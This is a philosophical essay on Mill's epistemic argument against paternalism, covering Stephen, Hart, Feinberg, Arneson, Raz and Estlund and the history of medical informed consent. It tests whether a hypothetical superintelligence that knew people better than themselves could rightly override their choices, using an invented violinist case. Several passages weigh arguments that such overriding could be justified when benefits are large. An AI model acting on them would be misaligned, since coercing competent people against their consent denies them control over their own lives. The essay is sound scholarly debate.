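# Mill's epistemic argument against paternalism and the case of a superintelligence

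## Mill's argument that each person is the best judge of their own interests

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice, against her will, for her own good. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is paternalistic if its purpose is to protect the riders. A doctor acts paternalistically if he withholds a diagnosis to spare a patient distress when she wants to know it. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that nobody may treat a competent adult this way. One of his reasons, the epistemic argument against paternalism, was that outsiders know less about a person's good than she does, so their attempts to force it on her tend to fail.

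Mill was thinking of legislators and public opinion. Doctors, economists who study people's mistakes, and computer models that predict behaviour have since become more credible outside sources of knowledge about a person's interests. The extreme case is a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including the understanding of individual people. If such a system knew a woman's feelings and likely future better than she did, the epistemic argument might fail to rule out letting it decide for her, or might even favour doing so. How much of the argument would fail depends on which of Mill's premises rely on outsiders being ignorant.

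The *Paternalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions for paternalism. One party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without her consent, and does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good. The second condition covers more than acting against her will, since a person cannot consent to something she never hears about. Mill's argument bears most directly on cases where a person has made up her mind and someone else overrides her decision. He allowed others to inform her, advise her, plead with her and act with her consent, none of which overrides her decision. He even allowed them to press unwanted advice on her, provided that she remained the final judge.

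A person's interests are what makes her life go well for her, whether or not she knows it. If they were simply whatever she wanted at the moment, she could never be wrong about them, and Mill's claim would need no argument. Mill plainly thought people could be wrong, since *On Liberty* discusses rashness, obstinacy and people who cannot live within their means.

### The argument in chapter 4

The core of the argument takes up a few sentences in the fourth chapter, where Mill asks how far society's authority over the individual extends. In order, the steps are these:

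1. The knowledge premise: a competent adult knows her own feelings and circumstances better than any outsider does.
2. The care premise: she is the person most interested in her own well-being.
3. Outsiders who overrule her have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and which, even when true, often misfire in the individual case.
4. Therefore, when outsiders overrule her for her own good, they will probably choose worse for her than she would have chosen herself.

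Mill stated the knowledge premise strongly, writing that the "most ordinary man or woman" has means of knowledge "immeasurably surpassing" those that anyone else can have. He was comparing only knowledge of a person's own feelings and circumstances, and did not suppose that an ordinary patient knows more medicine than her doctor. The patient's advantage is access, because she lives with her feelings and circumstances all day, while other people look at them from outside. Mill gave no argument that this gap could never close, and in 1859 he had little reason to look for one.

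In the care premise, "interested" has its older sense of having a stake. Mill called other people's interest in a person's well-being trifling next to her own, and society's interest in her fractional and indirect. He made an exception for "strong personal attachment". A devoted husband may care about his wife's well-being as much as she does, so the argument against his deciding for her has to rely on what he does not know. If an official is well informed about her, the argument has to rely on how little he cares. A human who both knew her thoroughly and cared about her deeply would also be a difficulty for Mill, so the problem is not limited to a superintelligence.

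The step about general presumptions explains why good information about people in general does not help much. A legislature makes rules for classes of people. Most people who gamble heavily may come to regret it, but a particular gambler might not. Mill thought that even a correct presumption was as likely as not to be misapplied, because the people applying it would know the case only from outside.

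A few pages later, Mill judged outsiders more harshly. He held that the majority is more often right than wrong about duties to others, since it only has to judge how some conduct would affect its own members. Its opinion about private conduct is at best some people's view of what is good for other people, and often not even that, because the majority consults only its own distaste. Mill asked his readers to imagine a mainly Muslim country that forbade everyone to eat pork, and he pointed to Spain, where the law allowed only Roman Catholic public worship. The people behind such rules had hardly tried to find out what was good for those they constrained. These are failures of care at least as much as failures of knowledge, and better information alone would not have corrected them.

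### A conclusion about likelihood

Mill wrote that "the strongest of all the arguments" against public interference in personal conduct is that, when the public does interfere, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". This is a claim about probability, and he made the same kind of claim in Book V, chapter 11 of *The Principles of Political Economy* (first published in 1848), which deals with the limits of government. He wrote there that most people take a more intelligent view of their own interest than a legislature or an official could. He considered this sound as a general rule, but immediately listed large exceptions.

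The conclusion depends on how likely an outsider is to be right about a person's interests. Suppose that she prefers one of two options, the outsider prefers the other, and exactly one of them is better for her. Let *p* be the chance that the outsider is right. Let *S* be what she gains if an override moves her to the better option, or loses if it moves her to the worse one. Let *C* be the harm from the constraint itself, including her resentment and the danger of giving someone that power. On average the override is worth (2*p* − 1)*S* − *C*. Mill put the majority's chance of being right about private conduct at about one half. At *p* = 0.5 the first term is zero, so the override is worth −*C*. If the outsider is right nine times in ten, the override is worth 0.8*S* − *C*, which is positive whenever *S* is large compared with *C*.

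Mill wrote that the errors a person makes against advice and warning are far outweighed by the evil of letting others constrain her to what they think is her good. But he asserted this without trying to measure it, and even showing that the harm is large would not prove the principle he announced in his first chapter, which has no exceptions for competent adults. Under that principle, a person's own good is never enough to justify compelling her, and in what concerns only herself her independence is "absolute".

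If paternalism usually does more harm than good, a flat ban may be justified when the exceptions are hard to identify. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, much depends on whether anyone can identify them in advance. If someone can, the rule should allow for them. Otherwise, a rule with no exceptions may do better than case-by-case judgment, even though it will sometimes forbid interference that would have helped. This is a respectable defence of a flat ban, but it holds only as long as nobody can reliably identify the exceptions.

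### The limits Mill set

Mill took the argument to depend on a person's competence to judge, and he restricted it accordingly. The principle of liberty covers only people "in the maturity of their faculties". This excludes children, and in the *Principles* Mill added people whose mental condition leaves them unable to judge. He wrote that in their case the foundation of the rule against interference breaks down entirely, because the person with most at stake is no longer a competent judge. The factory laws of his day classed women with children, but Mill refused to do so. He held that women were as capable as men of managing their own affairs and that only an unjust social position prevented them from doing so.

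Mill also excluded whole societies that he considered "backward", for which he accepted despotism so long as it aimed at improvement and achieved it. Few readers today would defend the passage, but in it Mill also says that compelling people for their own good stops being legitimate once they can be guided to their own improvement "by conviction or persuasion". An adult who has passed that threshold does not drop back below it because someone much cleverer has come along, so Mill's exception for children gives no direct support to the idea that all humans would be children beside a superintelligence.

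The best-known exception is the unsafe bridge. A man is about to step onto a bridge that others know to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill wrote that they may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river. Philosophers have used the example to distinguish soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist would stop the man only to make sure that he knows about the danger, and would then let him go on, even to his death, if that is what he wants. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. Mill's reason for the exception, that the man does not want to fall, places him with the soft paternalists.

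Mill wrote that when an act carries only a danger of harm, nobody but the person himself can judge "the sufficiency of the motive" for running the risk. Others may warn him but may not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to reflect. Mill applied similar reasoning to the sale of poisons. He thought the law could require a warning label, since no buyer could want to be unaware of the danger. But it should not require a doctor's certificate from every buyer, because that would sometimes prevent people from getting the drug for a good use.

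In the *Principles*, Mill makes the exception that most weakens the knowledge premise. He wrote that the presumption in favour of a person's own judgment holds only where that judgment rests on actual, and especially present, experience. The presumption weakens when she decides irrevocably now what will be best for her at some distant time. If she binds herself for life, perhaps when young and without knowing what she is undertaking, her agreement alone is almost no evidence that the arrangement is good for her. Mill had long contracts in mind, and marriage above all. In *On Liberty* he applied similar reasoning to a person who sells himself into slavery. A voluntary choice is evidence that what someone chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable, but a slave can no longer supply such evidence because he has given up all his later choices. Mill thought the law should refuse to enforce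 such engagements, or release people from them when they can show good cause, but he did not propose that anyone else make the irrevocable choice for them.

Raphael Cohen-Almagor, in *Between Autonomy and State Regulation*, collects many more cases in which Mill accepted state action, from compulsory schooling to limits on marriage, and concludes that Mill's paternalism was "elastic". The list shows a gap between Mill's sweeping principle and his practical advice. But it is weaker evidence against the epistemic argument than it looks, because Cohen-Almagor counts measures that prevent harm to others along with measures that protect people from themselves. Compulsory schooling protects the child against a negligent parent, and Mill never said that a parent is the best judge of a child's interests.

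### How much weight the argument carries in Mill

As a utilitarian, Mill held that the rightness of conduct ultimately depends on the happiness it produces. Scholars have long asked how a utilitarian could endorse a ban on paternalism with no exceptions. Piers Norris Turner answers with what he calls the competence view in *The absolutism problem in On Liberty* (2013), and develops it further in *The Arguments of On Liberty* (2020). On his reading, the epistemic argument is enough on its own to justify the ban. When designing institutions, Mill tended to give each kind of decision to whichever available party was most likely to make it well. He believed that a competent adult always has the best chance of judging her own good correctly, though she will sometimes get it wrong. It would therefore always be irrational to replace her judgment with one more likely to be mistaken, so the ban needs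 no exceptions.

Turner supports this with two parallel cases. Mill wanted local authorities to handle purely local business because central government lacks detailed knowledge of local people and things. In a letter of 1865, he also held that one civilised country should not interfere in another's internal affairs because it has "no chance of properly understanding" them. In both cases, Mill based a firm rule on who knew more. Turner notes that the same way of thinking lay behind Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes.

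In chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, Mill also argues from individuality that people develop by choosing for themselves and that a person's own way of life is best for her because it is her own. Turner thinks this supports a general presumption against interference, which other considerations can outweigh, and that only the claim about competence could make a ban on paternalism absolute. He adds that modern psychology and behavioural economics have probably undermined that claim, and that Mill could have dropped the absolute ban and kept the rest of his case for liberty.

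Jonathan Riley, in *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem* (2024), rejects this. Mill knew without modern psychology that competent adults act foolishly, and he wrote at length about their folly and "depravation of taste". Riley concludes that Mill knew other people are sometimes better judges of a person's good than she is, and forbade them to overrule her anyway. He therefore bases the ban on a moral right that Mill derived from utility, rather than on competence. Riley takes Mill's general happiness to mean the happiness of each person separately, not a lump sum. He counts a person's freedom to choose as part of the outcome, alongside the consequences of what she chooses. He also relies on Mill's doctrine that some pleasures are higher in kind than others. On this reading, the security that people enjoy when their rights are safe is a higher pleasure, and no quantity of a lower pleasure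 can make up for its loss, so overruling someone could never benefit her enough to justify it.

Each reading has trouble with some of the text. Turner better explains chapter 4, where Mill defends the limits of social authority by appealing to knowledge and stakes, and he accepts Mill's own statement about which argument was strongest. His reading fits the threshold in chapter 1 less well. If authority belonged to whoever judged best, it would be odd for compulsion to become illegitimate once a person can respond to persuasion, however much better someone else might judge. Turner could reply that Mill also took anyone past the threshold to be the best judge of her own affairs. Riley explains why the existence of fools did not worry Mill, but his explanation requires an infinite gap in value between the pleasures of justice and those that conflict with it. Much of his evidence for that gap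 comes from a passage about natural kinds in Mill's *System of Logic*, and he grants that Mill's account of how the higher pleasures arise remained a hypothesis.

The disagreement matters in practice if some party can judge each person's good better than she can. On Turner's reading, the absolute ban on paternalism would then lose its basis. On Riley's reading, nothing would change, because Mill had already allowed that better judges exist. Arguments from rights have a long history outside Mill, and some never relied on the epistemic argument.

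### What a superintelligence would change

By assumption, the superintelligence has a far better model of human psychology than any person has, and a better model of each individual than she has of herself. It would predict more accurately than she could how she will feel in ten years, which of her fears will fade, and what she will regret. This contradicts the knowledge premise. The step about general presumptions also fails, because the system would judge her case from detailed knowledge of her rather than apply a rule about people like her. So does the defence of a flat ban that relied on nobody being able to identify the exceptional cases.

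The assumption about what the system knows does not affect the care premise, because a system can know a person thoroughly without giving her good any weight. Mill considered a similar case when writing about trade and industry in the *Principles*. He granted that a government may have excellent information and hire the best talent available, but answered that these advantages do not make up for its "inferior interest in the result". He added that even a government wiser than any single citizen must know less than all the citizens together. This second point works for an economy, in which thousands of people try different methods and the better ones spread. It has little force for one person deciding about her own life, because the combined knowledge of her fellow citizens is mostly irrelevant to that decision.

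Two parts of the probabilistic argument therefore still apply to a superintelligence. These are the premise that each person cares most about her own well-being, and whatever harm comes from allowing anyone to override people at all. More of the argument may still apply if a person's own values partly determine what is good for her, because her judgment would then be more than a report that a better-informed observer could correct.

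### The violinist

An invented case helps show which kind of knowledge is in dispute. A professional violinist has a tumour in her hand. Surgery would give her a 90% chance of being alive in ten years but end her playing. A milder treatment would give her a 75% chance and leave her able to play. She is a competent adult who understands both figures, and she chooses the milder treatment. A superintelligence predicts that if she had the surgery, she would later be glad of it.

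The medical facts are the two percentages, which mean that of a hundred patients like her, surgery would leave fifteen more alive after ten years. Mill's argument gives her no special authority about these facts, because its knowledge premise covers only her own feelings and circumstances. If she had misheard the figures, she would be like the man at the bridge, and anyone could rightly stop her long enough to correct the mistake.

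Mill thought the patient was better placed than others to know how she would feel in the future, but she would not have that advantage over a superintelligence. Its prediction that she would be glad of the surgery still doesn't show that surgery is the better choice, because she might also be glad she chose the milder treatment, if she survived. To compare the two options, the system would need to predict how she would feel after each. It would also need some way to weigh a life that goes well against a greater risk of dying.

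That weighing involves her ends, the things she wants her life to be for. If we count being dead in ten years as 0, being alive and playing as 1, and being alive without playing as *v*, the milder treatment is the better gamble when 0.75 is greater than 0.90*v*, which means when *v* is less than five-sixths. That threshold comes from the medical odds, but whether life without the violin is worth more or less than that to her is not a medical question. If the answer depends only on how happy she would be, the superintelligence can estimate it better than she can. If it depends partly on what she cares about now, no forecast of her feelings can replace her choice. The Stanford entry makes a related distinction between mistakes about facts and mistakes about values. Even a cautious paternalist would hold back someone who jumps from a window believing that he will float down. It would take a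 stronger kind of paternalism to stop someone who jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important, since he is not wrong about any fact. The violinist has no false belief about her treatment, but she may be mistaken about how much she will mind losing the violin, which is somewhere between a mistake about facts and a mistake about values.

Mill's own exceptions give the system little justification for coercing the violinist. The harm she faces is possible but not certain, so by his rule others may warn her but may not force her. Telling her the prediction would be such a warning, like the label on a poison. Mill also lets others turn a man back from an unsafe bridge, but that man loses nothing he wants, whereas the violinist would lose her playing.

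The exception for irrevocable choices is harder to set aside. She has played for years and knows what a life with the violin is like, but she has no experience of living without it, and Mill would have trusted her judgment of that life less. But his remedy was to let people out of commitments they had come to regret, which is impossible here because nobody can give her back her hand after the operation, or her life if the milder treatment fails. Overriding her choice would impose one irrevocable outcome in place of the risk of another, and nothing Mill wrote about contracts gives an outsider the authority to do that.

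## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide: critics and liberals from 1873

James Fitzjames Stephen, a fellow utilitarian, attacked Mill's premises directly in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*. It ran anonymously in the *Pall Mall Gazette* over the winter of 1872–73 and came out as a book in March 1873, fourteen years after *On Liberty*. Stephen was an English lawyer who had served on the Viceroy's council in India and later became a judge. His main complaint against the epistemic argument was that Mill had not proved what it needed, that most adults know their interests so well, and are so inclined to pursue them, that nobody could ever do them good by compelling them. The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin quotes this complaint in *Paternalism* (1971).

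Stephen's complaint concerns motivation as well as knowledge. According to Mill's care premise, each person has the largest stake in her own life, but a heavy drinker can have everything at stake and go on drinking. A friend who knows no more about him than he knows himself might still help him by locking up the bottles. Stephen's objection to Mill therefore does not depend on an especially wise outsider.

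Stephen valued liberty only as a means to society's well-being, as Stuart Warner explains in Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993). He wanted to weigh compulsion against freedom in particular cases rather than settle the matter beforehand with a simple principle. But he also thought that law and public opinion should always respect privacy. Regulating friendship or family life this way, he wrote, was like trying to remove an eyelash from someone's eye with a pair of tongs. His objection is that law and public opinion are too clumsy for the task, so it might not apply to an outsider who could intervene much more precisely.

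By 1963, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart regarded the knowledge premise as out of date. In *Law, Liberty and Morality* he argued, against the judge Patrick Devlin, that the criminal law should not punish homosexuality merely to uphold morals. He agreed with Mill about enforcing morality but disagreed with him about paternalism. In a passage that Gerald Dworkin quotes, Hart wrote that Mill's protests against paternalism might now seem "fantastic", partly because of "a general decline in the belief that individuals know their own interest best". He thought Mill had assumed that the average person had the psychology of a middle-aged man whose desires are fairly fixed and who knows what will satisfy him.

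Hart was reporting a shift in opinion, which proves little about how well people judge. Thaddeus Pope notes that many philosophers have endorsed paternalism for the good it can do but far fewer have defended it with care, and he gives Hart as an example of the first group. Still, liberals who shared Hart's doubts but disliked paternalism now needed an objection to it that would hold even when the outsider was right.

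### Consent in advance

Gerald Dworkin found two arguments against paternalism in Mill. The first is based on weighing good and bad consequences, and Dworkin thought it could establish only a presumption against paternalism. The second is that choosing is valuable in itself, however unwise the choice. Dworkin considered the second argument stronger, but he thought it permitted more paternalism than people might suspect, since some restraints protect a person's ability to choose later.

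Dworkin used consent to set the limits of paternalism. Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders, so they did not wrong him by holding him there. Citizens have rarely asked for a paternalistic law in this way, so Dworkin asked what fully rational people would agree to in advance, knowing that they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or unreasonable. He suggested that they would take out "social insurance policies" against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, and against dangers that people know about but fail to take in.

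They would also require the authorities to prove the harm to a high standard and to choose the least restrictive remedy, even if it cost more. Dworkin distinguished a seat-belt requirement, which hardly interferes with driving, from a ban on mountaineering, which could take away an activity central to someone's idea of who she is.

Dworkin's account doesn't assume that individuals know best, since it starts from their awareness that they often don't. But the amount of paternalism it allows depends on how competent and well-meaning the decision-makers are. He thought rational people would keep interference to a minimum because they know about "the resources of ignorance, ill-will and stupidity available to the lawmakers". A superintelligence would be neither ignorant nor stupid, so people who trusted its intentions might rationally agree to much more interference.

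What people would agree to also differs from what they have agreed to. Dworkin warned that a dispute about what rational people would accept may really be a moral disagreement. A superintelligence might settle even that dispute better than anyone else, but knowing what a woman would have agreed to does not make it true that she agreed. Only her own consent, like the consent Odysseus gave, would do that.

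### The right to decide badly

Richard Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980) defended Mill's absolute ban on paternalism against critics such as Gerald Dworkin. One objection to the ban is that if the aim is to preserve a person's future freedom, restricting her now may be worthwhile because it may leave her with more options in ten years. Arneson answered by separating freedom, which is roughly the opportunity to do as one wants, from autonomy, which is the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for the results. The restriction may increase her freedom over time, but it reduces her autonomy because an outsider makes the decision for her, whether or not the outsider decides well.

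Joel Feinberg developed this idea most fully in *Harm to Self* (1986), part of a four-volume work on the limits of the criminal law. He compared a person's authority over her own life to a nation's sovereignty over its territory. In a later and much more critical essay, *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson quotes Feinberg's central claim that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", so he must decide what to do with it "for better or worse". Feinberg contrasted this with Mill's position, which he took to oppose paternalism only because opposing it leads to greater happiness.

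Feinberg protected only choices that are "voluntary enough". Coercion, factual mistakes, bad reasoning and agitation all make a choice less voluntary, and he required more voluntariness when the possible harm was greater or harder to reverse. He did not require the choice to be reasonable, because a foolish decision can be entirely voluntary.

The knowledge premise could matter again here, because a superintelligence could find factual mistakes behind almost any human decision, including mistakes about how the person will feel later. If every such mistake disqualified a choice, nobody would be sovereign over anything important. Feinberg's theory therefore needs a standard that ordinary adults can meet, and Arneson observes that setting the standard too high would trivialise the position. Even a moderate standard leaves the hard case of someone who hears an accurate forecast that matters to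 her decision and wrongly refuses to believe it.

A forecast of regret does not have this effect by itself. Arneson illustrates Feinberg's view with young people who start smoking because it suits their self-image, though they know that older people tend to regret having started. Their choice may still be voluntary enough, because Feinberg gives the present self the authority to decide for the future one. Gerald Dworkin was less sure. He described a man who refuses to wear a seat belt because he gives enormous weight to the inconvenience, but who would admit after a crash that the inconvenience had not been so bad. Dworkin thought this predicted admission gave some sense to the idea that the man had weighed his values wrongly, although he agreed that people are more reluctant to accept interference over values than over facts.

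### Respect for a fallible judge

Michael Cholbi argues in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016) that paternalism wrongs people by intruding on their rational will. His example is a recovered alcoholic who wants to keep her adult child from drinking. She could shield him so thoroughly that he never thinks of drinking as worth doing, which interferes with what Cholbi calls the power of recognition. If he already knows about drinking, she could exaggerate its dangers, which interferes with discrimination, the power to choose among possible ends. If he has decided to stay sober, she could hide an invitation to a bar, which interferes only with satisfaction, the power to carry out his own decision. Cholbi thinks shielding him is the worst of these, other things being equal, because it determines what he can consider, and hiding the invitation is the mildest.

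One objection is that the mother's mistrust may be accurate. Cholbi grants that people often reason badly and that others may have good evidence of it. He answers that respecting a person means treating her will as authoritative because it is hers, provided that she has a minimum of rational competence. Respecting fallible people means continuing to respect them when they make mistakes. A superintelligence's better reasoning would not push ordinary adults below this minimum, just as it would not push them below Mill's threshold for adulthood.

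Cholbi also objects that paternalists treat people as inferiors. A superintelligence would be correct to think its judgment superior, but this weakens his case less than it might seem to, because he regards the intrusion as fundamental and the insult as derived from it. A paternalist who ranks abilities accurately still intrudes.

### Raz's test of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz was more willing to base authority on superior judgment, within limits. In Raz's *The Problem of Authority*, published in 2006, the problem is how anyone could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". Nikolas Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out his answer. An authority in Raz's sense has a right to impose duties. Advice gives a person something to weigh along with everything else she knows, whereas a legitimate command also gives her a reason not to act on her own contrary weighing.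 The command is legitimate when it meets three conditions:

1. She would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority than by not following it.
2. The matter is one where complying with those reasons is more important than deciding for herself.
3. The authority bases its commands on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to her.

Raz also wrote that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects", though Kirby finds passages elsewhere in Raz that suggest otherwise. If Raz keeps the requirement, he can say that people who obey an authority remain self-reliant, because their own judgment led them to accept it. *Authority and Expertise* makes the related point that, in politics, an expert's directives are of little use to someone who finds it as hard to identify what they require as to work out the answer unaided.

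By assumption, a superintelligence meets the first condition. It would fail the third if it pursued some other goal, even if its commands happened to be good. But if it does weigh her reasons and she can know this, only the second condition limits its authority.

Raz bases that condition on the value of autonomy. He describes autonomous people as "part creators of their own moral world", who partly settle what is valuable for them by taking up projects, commitments and relationships. A woman would lose little of this autonomy by letting a machine work out the dose of a drug, but a great deal by letting it choose her husband, even if it chose well. Ronald Dworkin goes further than Raz with his endorsement constraint, the claim that nothing improves a person's life unless she accepts it as valuable.

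Someone has to judge which decisions the condition reserves for a person, and a superintelligence might judge that better too, but a correct judgment would still leave those decisions to her. The greater difficulty is that other reasons can outweigh autonomy in this sense. The worse her own choices are compared with the superintelligence's, and the more depends on them, the fewer decisions the condition is likely to reserve for her.

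### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise alone the "expert/boss fallacy." His reply to the would-be ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what should be done, but he treats who should rule as a separate question.

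One could fill the gap with the premise that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. In a debate hosted by Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund objected that we would then settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether they were correct. He proposed that a claim to superior knowledge can justify political authority only if it is acceptable from a wide range of reasonable viewpoints, including many mistaken ones. He conjectured that no such claim would meet this condition.

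His opponent, the economist Bryan Caplan, replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". This is a fair challenge to majority rule, but it has less force against a person deciding about her own life, since she can answer "because it is my life" and doesn't need to appeal to a majority.

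Estlund's conjecture depends partly on uncertainty about who the experts are. If a superintelligence had made accurate predictions in public for years, reasonable people might stop doubting its expertise, which would matter especially for proposals that AI should govern whole societies. Estlund's original point would still stand, because people can agree about who knows best without agreeing to obey.

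### When the benefits are large

Arneson eventually changed his mind, and in the later essay he concludes that the principled arguments against hard paternalism all fail. He argues that any right covers trivial infringements as well as grave ones, so the right to property protects even a spare shirt button. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates nearly every choice in life both infringe the right against paternalism, but the theocracy's infringement is far more serious. Arneson regards it as "fanaticism" to insist absolutely on the right when a person would lose little self-determination and the good at stake for them is enormous. Cholbi, who thinks paternalism is wrong in itself, also allows that a large enough benefit can justify it.

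Arneson adds an argument from fairness. People differ, through no fault of their own, in how well they choose. Good choosers gain little from paternalistic laws and poor choosers may gain a lot, so banning such laws tends to favour people who are already better off. Compared with a superintelligence, even the best human choosers would make avoidable mistakes, and almost everyone might sometimes gain from being overruled.

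If an outsider is always right, each override is worth *S* − *C*, where *S* is the benefit and *C* is the harm of the constraint. Arneson's argument requires only that *C* is sometimes small. Feinberg could answer that a right should not be weighed against benefits in this way, but that position required him to let people throw their lives away for trivial reasons if their choices were voluntary enough. Many readers will find this harder to accept than a seat-belt law, but Feinberg accepted it, and Arneson credits him with not evading it.

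The argument from large benefits is much less persuasive as a case for general supervision. Arneson himself counts autonomy as a key part of a good life and says that a life spent under other people's orders would not be good. A human legislature can pass only a limited number of seat-belt laws, but a superintelligence could find a small improvement to almost everything a person does. If it imposed these improvements, many slight losses of self-determination could add up to a grave one.

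### The violinist's choice

The violinist accepted a lower chance of survival to keep playing. Under Raz's test, a superintelligence could have authority over parts of her care, such as reading the scans and setting doses, where deciding well matters more than who decides. But she has built her life around playing, so Raz's second condition gives her a strong claim to choose for herself between playing and a better chance of survival, even if the system would choose better.

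Authority over her would not automatically include permission to force her. Estlund separates the moral power to require something from the moral permission to enforce it. A system that passed Raz's test might give her a duty to have the surgery, but it would need a further justification for sending orderlies to take her to the operating theatre.

Estlund's objection applies more directly, because he discusses medicine. He writes that it makes sense to defer to a medical expert, but that the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. The violinist might agree that the superintelligence is right about everything, including its prediction that she would later be glad of the surgery. That would give her a strong reason to consent, but nobody would have her permission to operate until she did.

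This argument from consent requires no claim about who knows best, and neither does the autonomy that Arneson defended in 1980 or, so long as her choice is voluntary enough, Feinberg's sovereignty. If she says that she would probably be glad later but does not want to become someone who no longer minds losing the violin, she has made no factual mistake for the system to correct. Cholbi needs to claim only that she is minimally competent. Gerald Dworkin and Raz do not assume that she knows best either, but they protect her less as the outsider's judgment improves.

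These differences matter more if the odds change. Suppose the milder treatment gave her only a 5% chance of being alive in ten years, against 90% with surgery. The milder treatment would be the better gamble only if life without playing were worth less than one-eighteenth of life with it. The benefit of surgery would be so large that Arneson's later argument might support forcing it on her, and Raz's second condition might no longer protect her choice. Feinberg would demand stronger evidence that her choice was voluntary, but would let her refuse if he got it.

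## Deferring to doctors: what medicine learned from the 1950s on

Estlund's distinction between a doctor's expertise and his permission to operate is fairly new to medical practice. For most of its history, medicine was the clearest example of experts deciding for other people's good. A doctor usually knows much more than his patient about what is wrong with her and what might help, and he usually wants her to recover, so neither ignorance nor indifference is an obvious objection to letting him decide. Expert deference, which means accepting someone's judgment because that person is more likely to be right, seems more reasonable in medicine than almost anywhere else.

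Doctors long took their authority to include control over what their patients knew. According to a BMJ editorial, *Talking to patients about cancer*, the French physician Samuel de Sorbière considered the idea of telling patients the truth in 1672, but feared that it could harm the practice of medicine and decided that it had no future.

### From concealment to informed consent

In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken published a survey of 219 doctors at a Chicago hospital, 90% of whom preferred not to tell a cancer patient her diagnosis. According to CancerNetwork, doctors in this period went against patients' wishes because they believed this was best for the patient, and they assumed that what was best for a patient was whatever was best medically.

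Novack and colleagues, in *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), gave the same questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97% preferred to tell patients they had cancer. The low response rate makes the exact figure unreliable, but the change was real. Even if everyone who didn't reply had favoured silence, more than a third of the staff would have favoured telling, compared with a tenth of Oken's doctors.

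Doctors in the two surveys held opposite policies with equal confidence, and both groups gave clinical experience as their main reason. Cancer treatment had improved between the surveys, so some doctors may have had good grounds for changing their minds. But Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors were still relying on emotional conviction rather than on proper studies of what happened to patients who learned the truth.

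Doctors who were candid about a diagnosis were not always candid about the prognosis. George Annas cites a 1982 Louis Harris survey in which 96% of Americans wanted to know if they had cancer, and 85% wanted a realistic estimate of how long they had if their type of cancer usually killed within a year. Only 13% of the doctors surveyed would have given a plain statistical prognosis to a patient with advanced lung cancer. Another 28% would have said that they could not tell, but stressed that most such patients live no longer than a year. A violinist treated by one of the other doctors might never have heard the two percentages on which her decision depends.

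The courts also moved towards disclosure. American law already required surgeons to get consent, and in a 1914 New York case Judge Benjamin Cardozo had affirmed a sane adult's right to decide what happens to her own body. But a patient's consent meant little while the doctor controlled what she knew. In *Salgo v. Leland Stanford* (1957), brought by a man who lost the use of his legs after a diagnostic procedure, a California appeal court introduced the phrase "informed consent". It held that doctors must disclose the facts a patient needs to consent intelligently, though it left them some discretion in discussing risks.

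Three years later, in *Natanson v. Kline*, the Supreme Court of Kansas considered the case of a woman with severe burns from radiation treatment for breast cancer. It affirmed her right to refuse treatment but measured the duty to inform by what a reasonable doctor would disclose. That left the standard to doctors, most of whom, on Oken's figures, preferred not to tell patients they had cancer.

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. changed the standard for disclosure by requiring doctors to tell patients whatever a reasonable person in their position would consider significant. The surgeon in the case had not mentioned a roughly 1% risk of paralysis before operating on a young man's back. The Supreme Court of California stated the reason for disclosure most directly that same year in *Cobbs v. Grant*, writing that weighing the risks against the patient's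 own fears and hopes is "not an expert skill".

The United Kingdom's Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which meant a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her about the risk because she expected women who knew of it to ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did stick, and he suffered severe disabilities. The obstetrician had predicted her patient's choice well enough, but she used the prediction as a reason to prevent that choice, a mistake that better prediction would not have corrected.

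### What a medical degree does not cover

The American bioethicist Robert Veatch developed the idea in *Cobbs* into a general argument that doctors do not know best. Groll (2011) quotes the argument at length in *What Health Care Providers Know* before disputing part of it. According to Veatch, every clinical decision includes a judgment about what is good for the patient. If the doctor aims only at her medical good, he leaves out most of what matters to her, and rational patients rarely want to maximise their health at the expense of everything else. If he aims at her good as a whole, he is making financial, spiritual and aesthetic judgments he has no training to make.

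Veatch thought the problem arose even within medicine. Prolonging life, curing disease, relieving suffering and preserving health are all medical goods, and they conflict. Knowing how much life a treatment adds and how much pain it causes does not tell a doctor how much pain a year of life is worth. *Measuring decision quality*, a study of breast surgery decisions, points out, for example, that women with early breast cancer have the same chance of survival whether surgeons remove the breast or remove only the tumour and follow with radiation, so the better choice depends on how each woman weighs appearance, radiation and the risk of recurrence.

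Groll accepts that treatment decisions involve values, but he thinks Veatch makes doctors too sceptical of their own judgment. He discusses Horace Johnson, a competent man with a gangrenous toe who refuses an amputation that would probably save his life. If Johnson thinks the toe will heal by itself, he and his doctor share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it, which is a question the doctor is expert in. If Johnson would rather die with ten toes than live with nine, they disagree about the goal itself. Groll argues that no study could settle that second disagreement, because medical findings cannot establish what matters in life.

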